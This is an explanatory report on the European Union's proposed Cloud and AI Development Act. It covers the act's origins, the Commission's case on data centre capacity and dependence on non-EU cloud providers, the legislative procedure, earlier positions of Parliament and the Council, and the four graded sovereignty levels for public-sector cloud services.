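# The Cloud and AI Development Act in the European Parliament and the Council

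## What is the Cloud and AI Development Act, and how does it become law?

The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) is a draft European Union law intended to expand computing capacity in Europe and make European users, especially public authorities, less dependent on cloud providers from outside the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 3 June 2026. As a regulation, it would apply directly in all 27 member states. It becomes law only if the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, approve the same text.

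Before the act was proposed, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, recommended one in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Draghi argued that Europe needs computing power and AI for its digital transformation, which it needs for long-term growth. Since then, a colder relationship with the United States has added a second motive, digital sovereignty, which is roughly the ability to act independently in digital matters.

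### Cloud services and why AI needs them

Cloud computing means using computing resources over a network, on demand, instead of buying and running one's own machines. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts cloud services by what the customer gets. With an infrastructure service, the customer rents processing power, storage or network capacity, such as a virtual machine on which to install an operating system. A platform service, such as Microsoft Azure App Service, adds tools for building and running one's own applications. An application service is finished software, such as an office suite or a videoconferencing program. All of these services run on servers in data centres. The share of EU enterprises that buy cloud services rose from 18% in 2014 to 53% in 2025, and among large firms it exceeds 80%.

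Large AI models rely on the cloud mainly for training, the stage at which a model learns from data. Training a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes high-performance computing that few companies own. Running the finished model takes less computing power. A small language model can run on an ordinary computer, while a large one needs powerful servers, which a company can buy or rent. The European Parliament's researchers point out that without the cloud, a company would have to pay for and maintain its own hardware for both stages. Simple AI models may not need the cloud at all.

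### The Commission's diagnosis

The case for the act rests on the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), a staff study that accompanies the proposal. The problems it identifies are that the EU has too little computing capacity and that its users depend on cloud and AI computing services from non-European companies.

Capacity here means data centre capacity, which the industry measures in watts because electricity limits what data centres can do. The Commission put installed capacity in the EU at 12.4 gigawatts in 2025 and estimated that demand exceeded supply by almost 3 gigawatts, about a quarter of installed capacity. The EU had 20% of the world's data centre capacity and the United States 42%, although their economies are of similar size. The 12.4 gigawatt figure comes from a consultants' count of commercial sites. It excludes companies' private facilities, where most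 dedicated high-performance computing is located, so total European capacity is somewhat larger.

The EU's limited data centre capacity is concentrated in a few places. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland account for 65% of the EU market, with most of it around Frankfurt, Paris, Amsterdam and Dublin. These hubs are running short of power and space. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, and grid operators have in effect stopped accepting new applications in Dublin, which has reportedly held up €8 billion to €10 billion of investment. Asking prices for small leases in shared European data centres have risen by 51% since 2022. Firms far from the hubs also face longer signal delays. A signal takes 10 to 15 milliseconds to travel from Poland to Frankfurt and back, compared with less than 5 between Frankfurt and Amsterdam. The delay hardly matters for most office software,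 but it can matter for a financial technology company in Warsaw, an example the Commission gives.

Europe depends on three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which hold around 70% of its cloud market. The industry calls providers of this size hyperscalers. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, have 2% each. European providers' combined share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since. Their revenues grew in those years, but much more slowly than the market. However, European companies, SAP in particular, remain strong in some kinds of business software.

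The European Commission explains the American lead largely by timing and scale. US government contracts gave the hyperscalers secure early income, starting with a $600 million award from the Central Intelligence Agency to Amazon in 2013, and this let them spend more than any European rival could. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025 alone, while the French provider OVHcloud had capital expenditure of €361 million in its whole financial year. Amazon offers around 200 services and OVHcloud around 80, so a customer who wants everything from one supplier tends to choose the American one. Leaving is then expensive because of fees for moving data out, proprietary formats and staff trained on one company's tools. The Commission does not think European services are worse. It found that European providers cover the core infrastructure and platform services well, with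 gaps in areas such as built-in AI tools, and that customers seldom use the full catalogue.

The Commission cites prices and foreign law as reasons why it matters where a provider has its headquarters. The concern about prices would apply to any dominant supplier. After the US company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software many data centres use to run virtual machines, users reported price increases of 800% to 1,500%. The legal concern is partly about access to data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data, wherever in the world it stores them. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities. Another fear is that a foreign government could force a provider to cut off a service, a power known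 as a "kill switch". The Commission cites the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. His case shows that such a cut-off is possible, but a single case involving a sanctioned official is weak evidence of how likely one is for a ministry or a hospital.

The shortage of capacity and the dependence on foreign providers are connected, since cloud services need data centres and investors build data centres only if they expect customers. But fixing one problem may not help with the other. The Commission counts data centres in the EU towards capacity even if non-EU companies own them, but it measures dependence by where providers have their headquarters. A new Amazon data centre in Spain would therefore add to Europe's capacity without reducing its dependence, and might increase it. This could well happen,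 since the Commission expects the three hyperscalers to account for 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028.

### The proposal and the sovereignty package

The Commission proposed CADA as part of the European Technological Sovereignty Package, a set of measures on semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open-source software. Le Maistre (2026), in *EC bigs up its tech sovereignty 'package'*, described the package the next day as an attempt to give the region greater digital sovereignty. It contains two draft laws, CADA and the Chips Act 2.0, which revises the EU's semiconductor law. It also includes an Open Source Strategy, and the Commission wrote some of the strategy's measures into CADA. The two draft laws go through Parliament and the Council separately. Industry ministers, for example, debated the Chips Act 2.0 on 24 September 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness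 Council* (2026).

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) has four main parts. It would fund joint research and innovation in cloud and AI. It would speed up permits for data centres, partly through acceleration zones, with the aim of tripling EU capacity in five to seven years. It would grade cloud services on four levels of protection from foreign control and require each member state to assess which level its public activities need. It would also let public buyers favour bids that strengthen the European supply chain.

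The Commission argues that a new law is needed because existing ones do not ensure sovereignty. The Data Act makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers, but gives them no reason to choose a European one. The Digital Markets Act can impose duties on dominant platforms, but the Commission had not yet designated any cloud service under it when it proposed the new law. EU cybersecurity law deals mostly with technical security. The European Parliament's researchers report that several European companies and organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

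### From proposal to law

The act follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council decide on an equal footing, according to *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a summary in the Legislative Observatory, the European Parliament's public database of EU lawmaking. Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the formal stages, but much of the bargaining happens in meetings that the treaty does not mention.

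In Parliament, the proposal goes to a lead committee, and other committees may add opinions. The lead committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's amendments and later heads its negotiating team. Each of the other political groups can name a shadow rapporteur to follow the proposal and negotiate compromises. The rapporteur presents a draft report, members propose amendments, and the committee votes on the result and whether to open talks with the Council. Parliament's president then announces that decision in plenary, the meeting of all members. If members or groups making up at least a tenth of Parliament ask for a vote in time, the plenary decides whether to grant the negotiating mandate. Otherwise, the committee's text becomes the mandate.

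The Council works in parallel. National officials first go through the text article by article in a working party, which for digital files is normally the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. That group received a presidency note on the planned act, the Council of the EU's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2025), for its meeting of 30 September 2025, eight months before the proposal. The member state that holds the Council presidency chairs the working party and drafts the compromises. Ireland has held the presidency since July 2026. CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, reports that CADA was among the files on which Ireland intended to make progress. Issues the officials cannot settle go to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels and then to ministers.

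Once enough states agree, ministers adopt a general approach, the Council's position for its talks with Parliament. If they are not ready, the presidency can present a progress report, which describes the state of the work and does not commit any government. At a meeting in June 2026, telecommunications ministers approved a general approach on European business wallets, a digital tool for companies' dealings with each other and with public authorities, and heard progress reports on the Digital Networks Act and on a cybersecurity package (Council of the EU, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026*, 2026).

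Once Parliament and the Council each have a mandate, they meet the Commission in closed negotiations called trilogues. Parliament's team and the Council presidency trade concessions until they agree on a common text or give up. Any deal is provisional. The ambassadors and the lead committee check that they can accept it, lawyers and translators finish the text in all the official languages, and then the plenary and the Council each vote. The presidents of the two institutions sign the act, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. It enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication. Many regulations set a later date from which their rules apply.

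Most laws pass this way at first reading, for which the treaty sets no deadline. If the Council rejects Parliament's first-reading position, it adopts its own and a second reading begins, in which each institution has three months, extendable by one. Parliament then needs a majority of all its members, including those absent, to amend or reject the Council's text. If the two still disagree, a conciliation committee has six weeks, or at most eight, to find a compromise, and the proposal fails if it finds none.

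Two advisory bodies also give non-binding opinions. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) represents employers, workers and other interests. The EESC's *Cloud and AI Development Act* supports the aim of reducing dependence, but warns against taking the financing for granted. It recommends making cloud and AI infrastructure a protected priority in the EU's next long-term budget, and asks the Commission to publish an overview of the EU financing available. The European Committee of the Regions represents local and regional authorities. According to its *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act*, René Jansen, a Dutch member, leads the preparation of its opinion.

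The Council adopts the act by qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. Any 13 states can block the act by withholding their votes, because only 14 remain. A smaller group can block it if it has at least four members and more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together are well above 35% but would still need a fourth state. Outside conciliation, the Council can amend the proposal against the Commission's wishes only by unanimity.

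### The file on 6 December 2026

The Commission proposed the act on 3 June 2026, and the Council received it the same day. Ministers held a first political discussion on 9 June, in a debate on the technological sovereignty of public administrations. They welcomed the sovereignty package, as the Council of the EU reported, but took no position on the act. As of 6 December 2026, there is no confirmation of any later step, such as a committee vote, a plenary mandate, a general approach or a first trilogue. The European Parliament's Observatory summary lists no lead committee, rapporteur or vote. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported members' views on what the act should achieve on 11 November, which is evidence of debate but not of a mandate. Telecommunications ministers met again on 1 December and, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg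 Voices Support for Competitive European Satellite Solution, AI Cooperation* (2026), talked mainly about satellite services and the security of advanced AI. It is unconfirmed whether they also received a progress report on the act.

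## What had Parliament and the Council asked for before the proposal?

Neither institution has a confirmed position on the proposal itself, so their earlier requests are the best guide to what they want. Parliament went furthest, passing a resolution in January 2026 that called for the act and named some of what it should contain. The Council's side consists mostly of questions from successive presidencies to national governments, along with general appeals from ministers and national leaders. None of these texts is binding in the negotiations, although members of Parliament may find it awkward to abandon wording they have already voted for.

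### The Draghi report and the consultation

Mario Draghi's report of 9 September 2024 had no legal force, and readers have stressed different parts of it. Implement Consulting Group's *Clearing the cloud* (2025), a study made with Google, lists three aims for the act Draghi had in mind: common EU rules for sensitive cloud services, a single market without extra national restrictions, and more cooperation with the United States to secure access to cloud and data markets. In its proposal, the Commission instead stresses Draghi's call to regain control over data and cloud services and to expand computing capacity at home. Draghi gave some support to both readings. He wanted Europe to keep a foothold in sovereign cloud services, but he also called services that run on partly non-European infrastructure the second-best option available today, according to the European Parliament's research service.

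Later in 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen took up his recommendation. She told Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, to develop the act and a single EU-wide cloud policy for public administrations and public procurement.

The Commission opened a public consultation on 9 April 2025. It ran until 3 July, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Access to cloud and data markets across the EU and the US*, although Kroet's *Denmark to canvass member states on EU cloud plan, telecom rules* gave the deadline as 4 June. The consultation covered research, investment in data centres and secure EU-based computing. For secure computing, the Commission wanted European capacity for "narrowly defined highly critical use cases", a much smaller target than all public-sector computing. In slides from June 2025, the European Commission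 (2025) justified this by Europe's dependence on outside providers and listed poor access to the latest technology among the risks.

Companies that answered the consultation disagreed about what should count as European. Dassault Systèmes, a French software company, suggested that a sovereign provider should have its headquarters in the EU. Representatives of the hyperscalers did not want this condition. The German company SAP thought EU certification was enough without new rules, but the certification it had in mind, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS), did not yet exist. The member states had failed for years to agree on it, largely because they disagreed about whether it should protect data from foreign law.

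### How four groups rewrote the Knafo report

Parliament's industry committee was by then working on an own-initiative report, which Parliament writes without waiting for a proposal. Such a report creates no law, but it obliges the Commission to say whether it will act, as Kroet (2025) explained in *Mainstream political groups propose overhaul of far-right tech report*. The rapporteur was Sarah Knafo, a French member from the party Reconquête, who sits with the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group (ESN).

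Knafo's draft became public in February 2025. Open Future's *Deregulation disguised as Sovereignty* (2025), a hostile first reading from a digital policy organisation, highlighted her plan to scrap two regulations for every new one and her support for nuclear power. On cloud services, Knafo wanted to align the EUCS with SecNumCloud, a French standard that requires immunity from foreign laws and limits foreign corporate control. She also wanted to let member states reserve strategic contracts for European companies. Open Future disliked the draft as a whole but thought a European preference in procurement could win wider support.

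The mainstream groups refuse to cooperate with ESN, so having Knafo as rapporteur was a problem for them whatever her draft contained. By March, members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the liberal group Renew were preparing a rival text, according to Agence Europe's *Several MEPs preparing “counter-report” on European technological sovereignty*. The Greens joined them, and the four groups tabled their version as one amendment that replaced her draft. It covered 21 topics, while hers made six recommendations. Stieffatre, in *MEPs oust far-right from final report on technological sovereignty*, quoted Renew's negotiator, Michał Kobosko, saying that Knafo claimed a document "that bears no trace of her work".

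The committee adopted the text on 3 June 2025 by 63 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025). The roll call in the Parliament's *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025) shows that the four groups supplied 51 of the votes in favour, the conservative ECR group eight and ESN three. Knafo herself voted in favour. Eight of the nine members from the far-right Patriots for Europe abstained, and three of the four from the Left voted against. Knafo's recommendations remain only in the report's explanatory statement, on which members do not vote.

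The rewriting made the report much broader and weakened its demands on cloud services. Knafo had wanted to reserve contracts for European firms. The four groups instead wrote that criteria favouring European products "may be promoted" where critical dependencies exist. They also replaced the standard she had named with a request that the Commission propose a definition of a sovereign cloud.

Geese (2025), who negotiated for the Greens, blamed the EPP for this in *Success on the road to technological independence from Musk, Meta & Microsoft*. The Greens had wanted a commitment to buy mainly EU-made products and services, a definition of sovereign cloud as fully under EU jurisdiction and free from outside interference and dependencies, and a €10 billion technology fund. Geese wrote that the EPP opposed the procurement wording and the cloud definition, and that the weak result invited "sovereignty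 washing", selling foreign-controlled services as sovereign. This is one side's account of a closed negotiation, but it fits the adopted wording. It also means that the Greens and Knafo, who agreed on little else, both wanted stricter protection from foreign law than the compromise contained.

### The Council's questions and the leaders' appeals

The Council had taken up the general subject before Draghi reported. In conclusions of 21 May and 6 December 2024, ministers called for a coordinated EU approach that combined regulation, investment and incentives, according to the Danish presidency's discussion note of September 2025. Council conclusions are political statements of what governments would like from the Commission, and governments remain free to vote as they choose on a later proposal.

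Poland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025, opened the discussion of the act itself. It sent the Council's telecommunications working party a paper dated 25 February, the Council of the EU's *Boosting Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2025). The paper put installed data centre capacity in the EU at 8.3 gigawatts, but estimates vary a good deal by source, and the Commission later gave a figure of 12.4 gigawatts for 2025. Permits for a data centre took more than 20 months on average, and construction another 12 to 24. Training the very largest AI models would need a site of over a gigawatt, and the EU had none. The Polish presidency supported simpler permitting but pointed out that EU rules alone could not fix the delays, because national, regional or local authorities often hold the power to grant permits.

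It then asked the member states three sets of questions:

- How should the EU remove the bottlenecks for data centres, encourage sustainable ones and simplify permits?
- How could new data centres and very large AI facilities be spread evenly across the EU?
- How could the EU make sure that highly critical uses run on sovereign cloud capacity?

The Council recorded the debate. The Austrian Parliament's register of EU documents has an entry titled *Main takeaways from the debate on Boosting Cloud and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists a paper dated 25 April 2025 for the working party's meeting on 29 April. Individual governments' answers remain unconfirmed.

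Denmark took over the Council presidency in July and returned to the subject with six questions for a meeting on 30 September, where the Commission was to present early findings from its impact assessment. Two questions were about research, covering which technologies would matter most over the next five to ten years and which energy- and water-saving practices the act should promote. Two were about data centres. The presidency asked whether governments wanted public money for strategic projects and, if so, whether it should go to infrastructure open to several providers, to better use of existing capacity or to individual sites. It also asked what governance such projects would need.

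The last two questions were about autonomy. Poland had asked how to get critical uses onto a sovereign cloud, whereas Denmark asked which requirements for such a cloud were essential and which ones the EU should avoid, so that the concept stayed "proportionate and legally clear". It also asked which market problems existing laws could already solve and what open source could contribute. The questions suggest that some governments feared an overly strict definition, but a presidency writes such a paper to start a discussion, and it commits no one, including the presidency's own government.

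The European Council, where national leaders meet, is separate from the Council of the EU. It sets political priorities but has no vote on legislation. According to Parliament's researchers, it said on 23 October 2025 that Europe's digital transition should be sovereign and urged the Commission to propose an ambitious act. Agence Europe had described a draft beforehand in *European Council should call on Commission to remain ambitious*. The draft said that market fragmentation, infrastructure gaps and high energy prices were holding back growth, and it favoured European technological solutions. The word "ambitious" left the act's aims open, so a government that wants to exclude American providers from sensitive contracts and one that mainly wants more data centres could both have supported the request.

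A political declaration on digital sovereignty followed in November 2025, also without legal force. Its wording on the planned act is unconfirmed. Parliament's researchers report that France and Germany, the two largest member states, recommended using public procurement to help competitive and trustworthy European services emerge. On 5 December, telecommunications ministers approved the Council of the EU's conclusions on European competitiveness in the digital decade (2025). These were also a political statement, not a general approach.

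### What was still open in December 2025

A December 2025 briefing by Parliament's research service set out the choices the Commission had yet to make. It treated how to define secure European capacity as the main choice. The EUCS had already failed on this point, a deadlock that the EU Institute for Security Studies attributed to differences between member states.

The researchers described two models. The United States certifies cloud services for federal agencies through FedRAMP, a programme that tests encryption, incident response, staff and physical security, and risk management. The Commission had used the other model in a tender for its own cloud services, which set several levels of assurance for each objective. At the highest level, the technology and operations are under complete EU control and subject only to EU law. The choice of model mattered because tests like FedRAMP's can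 show that a service is secure without establishing who could order the provider to hand over data.

Non-European providers had also begun to sell "sovereign" versions of their services in Europe, which raised the question of how to treat them. The Institute for Security Studies thought these services could meet several sovereignty requirements but would not entirely remove the risk of outside interference. Italy already lets public bodies use hybrid services for even their most critical work, and hyperscalers can take part under conditions on encryption and operation. An EU rule that demanded complete European control would therefore conflict with Italy's policy.

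Microsoft had argued in the consultation that discrimination against non-EU suppliers would breach the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. The researchers contrasted this with a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on a supercomputer tender. The ruling suggested that EU institutions may include an "EU added value" criterion when they buy, though the case did not deal with ordinary cloud contracts or with national authorities.

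The choices about data centres were less divisive. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, proposed common permit procedures and a fast track for projects with social impact. Google and Deutsche Telekom, which disagreed on most sovereignty questions, both asked the Commission to keep the act consistent with the reporting duties that data centres already had under EU energy law. Finland's government did not want the benefits of new capacity to go mainly to companies outside the EU. On research funding, the briefing noted that the EU's auditors expected the comparable Chips Act to miss its target of a 20% share of the world market.

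### The resolution of January 2026

The full Parliament adopted the industry committee's report on 22 January 2026 by 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the resolution. The mainstream groups had again faced the problem of voting for a text that carried Knafo's name. Stieffatre reported in *European Parliament adopts Sarah Knafo’s report on EU sovereignty after political tug-of-war* that they responded with an amendment denouncing several parties, including her own Reconquête, for repeating foreign narratives. The amendment passed by 426 votes to 180, with 24 abstentions, and Knafo still voted for the resolution.

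The European Parliament's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2026) calls on the Commission to introduce a cloud and AI development act that would strengthen European data infrastructure, promote European cloud providers and build a single market for cloud and AI.

Parliament's procurement request allows a preference for European suppliers but does not require one. Parliament first asked the Commission to list Europe's critical digital dependencies, covering at least storage, identity and payment systems, communication platforms and the software behind them. It then said that public buyers' use of specific award criteria "may be promoted" in those areas, to make it easier to buy European products "where possible". heise online's *Digital liberation* reported that the Greens had wanted public buyers to choose EU-made products as a rule and justify any exception.

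On cloud services, Parliament saw a need for sovereign solutions for "certain categories of sensitive data" and asked for a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign providers. It noted that technical talks could not resolve the problem of foreign laws that apply beyond their borders. It asked the Commission to define a sovereign cloud in the planned act and to specify which uses the definition would cover, but did not offer a definition of its own. Elsewhere it said that critical infrastructure should fall under EU jurisdiction, but explained this as full compliance with EU law. An American provider could meet that condition and still be subject to the US CLOUD Act.

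The resolution mentions "open source first" and "public money, public code" only in a recital, part of the introduction, which says that interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, "might benefit" from such policies. Open source software is software whose code anyone may inspect, use and change, and "public money, public code" means that software paid for by taxpayers should be free for all to use. The operative part makes a looser demand, for open standards and for procurement that supports "open and interoperable" digital solutions. Some accounts suggest a larger role for open source. Geese wrote that the compromise included both principles, and heise online reported that Parliament had anchored "public money, public code" as a strategic foundation.

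Parliament was more specific about energy and money. It wanted governments to plan for data centres' growing electricity demand and to place the centres near available energy sources. It also wanted a dedicated sum in the EU's next long-term budget for digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which other services run.

Renew Europe (2026) quoted Kobosko as saying that the report outlined Parliament's position. That fairly describes the majority's position in January, but the report is not a negotiating mandate. Open Future's *Europe Talks Digital Sovereignty* (2025) had described the committee version more carefully, as legally non-binding but useful for setting the agenda. CENTR's *EU policy update May 2026* (2026) reported that the Greens and the S&D had each finalised a paper that month with their own demands on technological sovereignty, but neither paper represents the position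 of Parliament as a whole.

The European Commission replied to the resolution paragraph by paragraph in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), which refers to the act as still to come. It agreed that the EU needed a common definition of sovereign cloud and AI services, including on the reach of foreign laws, and said it still intended to finish the EUCS. It promised faster permits and high environmental standards for data centres. On funding, it pointed to its proposed European Competitiveness Fund, and on open source, to a separate strategy. It did not reply to the paragraph on award criteria in procurement, although it later proposed such criteria.

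### The requests and the proposal compared

The table compares the main requests with the June 2026 text. It draws on the Commission's explanation of its proposal and, for the acceleration zones, the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *EU tech sovereignty package implications*. "Fully" means that the proposal takes up the request, not that the measure would work. The table omits the presidency papers, which contained questions rather than requests, and the European Council's call for ambition, which is too vague to check.

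| Request | Who made it | What the June 2026 proposal contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An EU act on cloud and AI | Draghi, Parliament, European Council | The proposed regulation | Fully |
| Common rules for sensitive cloud services | Draghi | One EU framework for grading services, though each member state decides which level its activities need | Partly |
| A definition of sovereign cloud and of where it applies | Parliament | Criteria for four assurance levels; the uses depend on national risk assessments | Partly |
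| Cooperation with the US on access to cloud and data markets | Draghi | Market access for companies from partner countries that meet the required level, with no specific arrangement for the US | Partly |
| Award criteria that help public buyers choose European products | Parliament | Criteria for European added value in cloud procurement | Fully |
| A list of critical dependencies across digital infrastructure | Parliament | Risk assessments for cloud use only | Partly |
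| Support for open solutions through procurement and common standards | Parliament | Some measures from the Open Source Strategy | Partly |
| Planning of data centres around available energy | Parliament | At least one acceleration zone in each member state where data centre capacity is being deployed, chosen with grid capacity and clean energy in mind | Fully |
| A dedicated sum for digital public infrastructure in the next long-term budget | Parliament | None; the EU negotiates its long-term budget separately | Not at all |

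## How would the four sovereignty levels work, and why are they disputed?

Parliament had asked the Commission to define a sovereign cloud. Instead of giving a single definition, Title IV of the Commission's proposal grades cloud services on four Union assurance levels, and Article 30 obliges public bodies to buy services with at least the lowest grade. Level 1 depends mainly on where the data and the machines are, but from level 3 the main criterion is who controls the provider. An American-owned company could therefore serve many European authorities but not the most sensitive ones. Critics disagree about whether that is too strict or too lenient, and some doubt that 27 governments would apply the levels in the same way.

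The levels would apply to cloud services that authorities buy for their own exclusive use. Remote access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, but under recital 10 the system itself and its underlying model do not. If a ministry uses a chatbot, the levels would apply to its hosting and delivery, not to the model behind it.

### What each level requires

The criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) are cumulative, so a service that fails any criterion of a lower level cannot hold a higher one.

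A level 1 provider needs an establishment in the EU, and a foreign company's subsidiary counts. It must keep its infrastructure and its customers' data in the EU, including metadata and telemetry (the technical records a service produces as it runs). A public body can explicitly ask for an exception to either rule. Technical support may come from outside the EU if the provider keeps it secure and traceable. Only one criterion concerns foreign law. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not make companies report software flaws to the authorities before there is evidence that attackers have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so this criterion could exclude Chinese providers from even the lowest level. Level 1 does not test whether a foreign government can demand customers' data.

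Level 2 requires staff and technical support to be in the EU as well. AI systems operated by foreign companies may not be trained on data generated by using the service. The provider must document its software components and block remote functions that could disrupt the service. When security-relevant software comes from a foreign manufacturer, the provider needs a source code audit and a plan to replace the software if the manufacturer fails or a foreign government imposes restrictions.

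A company under foreign control can still reach level 2, but it must show that it has taken legal, technical and organisational measures that prevent its owners and their government from accessing customers' data, degrading or interrupting the service, or making the company enforce foreign sanctions that have no basis in EU or national law. European providers with subsidiaries abroad must separate the parent company from those subsidiaries, presumably because a foreign authority could otherwise pressure a subsidiary to reach data in Europe.

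Level 3 rules out foreign control of the provider and of the subcontractors involved in the service, unless the Commission has approved the foreign country. The proposal uses the European Defence Fund's definition of control, which is the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. A European subsidiary of an American group is therefore under foreign control, even if it operates independently. Level 3 also requires staff to be EU citizens.

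Level 3 still allows foreign software. S3NS, controlled by the French group Thales, sells a cloud service built on Google's technology, and a service of this type could pass the ownership test. The law firm Eubelius describes level 4 as requiring full control over the software supply chain and no interference from a non-EU country.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
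| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed with proven safeguards | Only from countries the Commission approves | Not allowed |
| Staff | No nationality or location rule | In the EU; citizenship and screening if the buyer needs them | EU citizens in the EU | At least as strict as level 3 |
| Technical support | May come from outside the EU | Only from within the EU | Only from within the EU, by EU residents and firms free of foreign control | At least as strict as level 3 |
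| Foreign software | No specific limit | Allowed with controls | Allowed with controls | Provider needs full control of the supply chain |
| Check | Self-assessment | Independent audit | Independent audit | Independent audit |

The criteria exclude hardware at every level. A level 4 service could run entirely on American processors.

### Who checks the services

Under Article 19, a provider that wants level 1 assesses itself and publishes a statement of conformity, for which it takes responsibility. All member states automatically recognise such statements from small and medium-sized companies. A larger provider must submit its statement and evidence to a national authority.

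Levels 2 to 4 require an independent audit under Article 20. The provider chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, which creates a conflict of interest that the article tries to limit. The auditor must not have audited the provider under the act in the previous ten years or sold it other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Its fee must not depend on the result. The provider must submit the audit report for review every year, to the same auditor or a different one.

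After a positive audit, the provider applies to the authority of the member state where it has its main establishment. Article 17 gives that authority 60 days to assess the evidence, although it can pause this period to request more. If it intends to approve the service, the other national authorities have 60 days to object. An authority whose objection fails can take the case to the Commission, whose decision is binding. Approval is valid throughout the EU.

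Under the legal text, auditors examine the service, while national authorities check the evidence, decide on recognition and supervise the provider afterwards. This gives the authorities a narrower role than Executive Vice-President Virkkunen described when she said they would be responsible for the audits, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

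Article 25 makes the authority in the provider's home country solely responsible for enforcement. This would put a heavy load on a few countries, since Microsoft and Google, for example, sell cloud services in Europe through Irish subsidiaries. If a German authority suspected that an Irish-based service no longer met its sovereignty level, it could ask the Irish authority to investigate and expect an answer within two months, but it could not impose a fine itself.

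Under Article 22, the Commission would run a public register, called the central repository, where buyers could look up recognised services and their levels. Withdrawn recognitions would stay visible for five years. Providers would have to report changes that might affect their level, such as a takeover by a foreign company. Member states would set the penalties for violations, and customers could claim compensation for damage.

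In an earlier tender for its own cloud services, which it awarded to four providers, the Commission used a score called the Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (European Commission, 2026). That score applied to one tender, whereas the levels in the act would determine who may sell to public authorities across the EU.

### How a public activity gets its level

The sovereignty risk assessment in Article 29 would determine which level an authority needs. Each member state would have to complete its first assessment within a year of the act's entry into force and repeat it at least every two years. The EU institutions would assess their own activities.

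A government would start by identifying the public activities that use cloud services and contribute to "the preservation of public order". These can be in national security, internal security, border management, defence, justice or law enforcement. They can also be in sectors such as energy, health and drinking water that are covered by the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law. The government would then assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4, considering how sensitive the data are and what harm unlawful foreign access or an interruption could do. All other public activities would need only level 1.

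The Commission would set the assessment method in implementing acts, which are detailed rules that a committee of member state representatives votes on. Governments would send the Commission their results within three months and say where they had departed from the method. If the Commission considered a level inappropriate, it could set a different one through another implementing act. If an assessment required an authority to change its cloud service, the authority would have at most 12 months to do so.

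Article 30(3) then requires authorities with public order activities to buy only services recognised at level 2, 3 or 4, but it does not require the level to match the assessment. On its own, this wording would allow them to buy a level 2 service for an activity that needs level 4. This is probably an oversight, since Recital 64 refers to the appropriate level, and Parliament and the Council could correct it in a few words.

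Article 30(4) allows an authority, in justified cases, to buy a service without the required recognition if the register offers nothing suitable and no reasonable alternative exists, if a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable bidders, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The authority may not qualify for an exception by writing an artificially narrow tender. The effect of these exceptions would depend heavily on how strictly courts and national authorities applied the conditions. An authority that has built its systems around an American provider's specialised tools could easily argue that nothing comparable exists.

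### When a foreign country's providers could reach level 3

Article 18 allows the Commission to approve "associated third countries", whose companies could then apply for level 3. A country must meet all of these conditions:

- The EU has adopted a relevant adequacy decision, which recognises that the country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's.
- The country has no power over the provider that would conflict with the Data Act's limits on foreign governments' access to non-personal data.
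- It cannot make the provider degrade or interrupt a service, or enforce sanctions and embargoes, unless these are legitimate under EU or national law.
- It has no measures that impede the supply of the provider's most advanced technologies and services.
- Its own cloud market is open to EU providers.
- It gives EU-controlled providers equivalent access to its public contracts for cloud services.

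Each company from an approved country would still have to pass an audit and demonstrate safeguards against foreign access and interruption, much as at level 2. The Commission would have to suspend, amend or repeal its approval if the country stopped meeting the conditions. The annex refers to these approvals as decisions under Article 19, but that article is about self-assessment, so the cross-reference needs correcting.

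The likely candidates are close partners. While preparing the act, the Commission discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, all of which have adequacy decisions. Even for them, the condition on sanctions could be difficult to meet, because each has sanctions laws that its companies must obey. The exception for measures that are legitimate under EU or national law would help where a country's sanctions match the EU's, but it is less clear what would happen where they differ.

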